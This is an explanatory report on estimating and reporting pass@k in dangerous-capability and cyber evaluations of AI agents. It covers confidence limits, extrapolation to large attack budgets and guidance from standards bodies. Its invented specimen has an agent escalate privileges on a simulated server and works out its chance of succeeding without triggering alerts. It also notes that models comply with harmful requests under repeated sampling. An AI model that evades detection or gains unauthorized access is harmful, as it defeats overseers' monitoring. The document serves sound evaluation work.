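| Successes and attempts for each task | Pass@1, pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts, and the uncertainty in both |
| Cost of each attempt, including failures | How many attempts an attacker can afford, and the expected cost per success |
| Who or what verified success | Whether the attacker has an equally good check, and how many passes may be false |
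| Whether attempts shared information | Whether the pass@k formula applies |
| What each failure would have cost | How likely a failure is to end the attack |

The last item takes extra work, because a simulated network with no defenders normally records no alarms. An evaluator could run ordinary detection software during the test and count the failed attempts that trigger it. This count would be only a rough guide, since a real defender might ignore an alert or notice something the software missed.

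Readers also need to know which settings the evaluator tried and discarded. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts whichever prompt it gets. An evaluator who tries ten prompts, 16 times each, and publishes only the results from the best-scoring prompt will report a success rate of about 23% on average. *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside testers, recommends choosing prompts and settings on one group of tasks and reporting results on another.

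### How much can a few attempts show?

If a model succeeds on 3 of 10 attempts at a task, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which implies a pass@10 of between 50% and almost 100%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval for the success rate narrows to between 21% and 40%.

When no attempt succeeds, one way to set an upper limit is to find the success rate p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

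$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At that rate, the chance of at least one success in k fresh attempts is:

$$1-0.05^{k/n}$$

| Attempts, none successful | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of success in 12 fresh attempts, at that limit | In 100 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 26% |

If a model fails a task in all 16 attempts, the standard estimator gives a pass@12 of 0%, but at 95% confidence the true figure could be as high as 89%. To show with the same confidence that pass@12 is below 10%, an evaluator would need 342 attempts without a success.

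The 89% is an upper limit, not a best estimate. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian method that gives both an estimate and a range. It starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, c successes in n attempts give an estimated success rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is 5.6% for no successes in 16 attempts. Averaging pass@12 over all possible rates, weighted by their updated probabilities, gives 41%.

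The choice of prior matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks that it cannot solve. With the uniform prior, Hariri and colleagues' formula gives an average success rate of 5.6% and a 95% range of about 4.5% to 6.6%, although the true rate is zero. They also allow priors based on earlier evidence, such as an older model's results. That could correct this error, but in their simulations too much old data made the rankings of new models less accurate. If evaluators publish the success counts, readers can choose their own prior.

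### Estimating success at budgets too large to run

An attacker may be able to make 10,000 attempts when the evaluator could run only 20. Any pass@k for k above 20 is then an extrapolation.

For one task with a known success rate, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over many tasks often behaves differently. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues found that it approximately followed a power law:

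$$-\log(\text{pass@}k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

Here a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how this slower curve arises. They confirmed the exponential pattern on individual tasks, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that models are meant to refuse. A model soon solves the easier tasks, so further gains in the average come from tasks on which it very rarely succeeds. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the number of tasks with success rates near zero also follows one. Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no such group of very hard requests, and its average rose faster than a power law.

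The hardest tasks can greatly affect the forecast while barely changing the data. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks that a model solves on 20% of attempts and 50 much harder ones.

| Success rate on the harder tasks | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 82% |
| 0.001% | 10.0% | 49.4% | 50.5% |

An evaluator who makes 20 attempts at each task makes 1,000 attempts in total at the harder ones. Even if the true success rate on those tasks is 0.1% per attempt, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 attempts fail. The evaluator then could not tell which row of the table applied, although the two pass@1000 values differ by more than 30 percentage points.

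Schaeffer and colleagues forecast pass@k by estimating how success rates are spread across tasks, including the share of tasks with no recorded success. On synthetic data, their method predicted the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual one, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found problems with both methods. The straight line often predicted success rates above 100%, partly because it treats the estimates for different values of k as separate evidence, although they all come from the same attempts. The earlier method of estimating the spread gave forecasts that were too low at large k.

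Their replacement assumes that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They fit it directly to the successes and attempts for each task. The forecast is then:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

B is the beta function. At large k, the share of tasks still unsolved shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). A small α means many tasks have success rates close to zero. Ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by 90% if α is 1, but by only about 21% if α is 0.1.

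They also make each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks affect the forecast most. They tested their approach on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. Using only a small part of those records, their approach estimated pass@k more accurately than the older methods for k up to 1,000.

The method assumes that attempts are independent and that each task's success rate stays fixed, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from failure. The researchers couldn't measure success rates below one in 10,000, and they note that frontier developers need forecasts for much larger k. The beta distribution also gives every task some chance of success, so the forecast approaches 100% as k grows, even if some tasks are impossible. An evaluator who publishes an extrapolated score should therefore also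 report the largest k measured directly and the number of tasks with no successes.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, has a guide for evaluators. It recommends running several trials of each test item, documenting the number, reporting uncertainty and keeping full logs. It also warns that the number of attempts affects pass@k, and that pass@k, a majority vote and a simple average measure different things, so evaluators should choose the one that fits what they want to measure. The guide doesn't recommend a value of k or match scores to threats. It leaves tests of agents, for which these choices matter most, largely to other documents, though it says many of its practices apply to those tests too.

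One of those documents is AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. Its practices are preliminary and voluntary, and NIST took comments on them until March 2026, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item and recognises that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour.

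The Princeton researchers want evaluations to be required to run each task repeatedly and publish how much the results vary between runs. They also want claims about a model to distinguish uses where a person stays involved from uses where the agent works alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for a person who checks its work but not for unsupervised use. This distinction is close to the one between the threat models behind pass@k and pass@1, although the researchers are mainly concerned with reliability in ordinary use. They ran each task five times, which is enough to reveal an inconsistent agent, but an agent that fails all five attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to 45% on it.

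The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires tests to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. One suggested way to do this is to adapt test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Extra attempts are one way to use that compute, so the principle supports setting k to the number of attempts a likely attacker could make, though it doesn't specify that number.

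The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the forum's member AI developers. It similarly recommends basing testing effort on what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. It also lists multiple runs as good practice and says that results may include confidence intervals.

Developers' reports haven't always given readers enough detail to check whether tests met these aims. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Detailed lists of the conditions used to draw out a model's abilities were among the less developed parts of all three reports. A year later, OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 on its cyber range still didn't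 show how many of the 16 attempts succeeded.

### The case for a single headline figure

Pass@1 is a good choice for a single score that is easy to understand and to compare across models. Hariri and colleagues tested models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts at each problem. On two of them, the ranking by average success became stable after about 44 and 27 attempts per problem, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best of the pass@k scores. However, they defined the correct ranking as the one given by average success over all 80 attempts, so the test favoured that measure. Their result also doesn't show that pass@1 is the right score for an attacker who can retry, and the reinforcement learning studies found that the ranking of some models on pass@1 reversed at large k.

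A limited budget is a stronger argument for trying each task only once. Suppose a model can't do half the tasks of some kind and succeeds on 60% of attempts at the others, so its average success rate is 30%. With 1,600 runs, an evaluator could try 1,600 tasks once each and estimate that average with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. With 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the standard error would be 3.1 points, because the result would depend more on which tasks the evaluator picked. One attempt per task is therefore the better design if the evaluator only wants pass@1 and has enough tasks.

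That design gives no measured pass@k, so an evaluator assessing a threat that involves retries has to run at least some of the tasks more than once. Once the runs are finished, publishing the counts takes almost no extra work and makes scores easier to compare. If one laboratory reports pass@12 and another reports pass@10, a reader with the counts can calculate pass@10 for both. An evaluator who wants to keep the test secret can identify the tasks by number.

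A report could compromise between a single score and a full table by plotting a curve. *The Capability Frontier* proposes plotting the best performance that a set of models can achieve at each level of cost. Its method corrects for single runs understating what models can do and for the best of several noisy runs overstating it. The curve would help a reader who knows the attacker's budget, but they would still need to know whether the attacker could recognise a success.

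### A specimen report

In this invented task, an agent starts with an ordinary user account on a simulated company server and must read a file that only an administrator can open.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 40, with settings chosen beforehand on other tasks |
| Successes | 4 |
| Cost | $12 per attempt on average, $480 in total |
| Verification | A program checked the file's contents, and two reviewers confirmed how the agent had obtained it |
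| Shared information | None, since the evaluator reset the server and the agent's memory each time |
| Failed attempts that triggered an alert | 9 of 36 |
| Successful attempts that triggered an alert | 1 of 4 |

The first case is a person who has a copy of the server and wants a working method of attack. They can see whether the file opens, so they can check results as well as the evaluator can, and alerts on their own copy don't matter. Ten attempts cost about $120 and give a 70% chance of at least one success, with a 95% interval of 25% to 93%. A budget of $1,000 buys 83 attempts, which is more than the evaluator made, but even at the low end of the interval for a single attempt, 2.8%, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. This person will probably get a working method for less than $1,000. They would still have to use it on the real server, and the test didn't measure how often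 a method found on a copy works there.

If the agent acts once on a similar server at a real company, with nobody checking its work, its chance of success is 10% (interval 3% to 24%). Only three of the 40 attempts reached the file without an alert, so its chance of succeeding unnoticed is about 7.5% (interval 2% to 20%). Its chance of triggering an alert, whether or not it succeeds, is 25%. If the agent could start again after every failure that raised no alert, its chance of eventually reaching the file would rise to about 31%. The reader would therefore also need to know whether the real server allows a second try.
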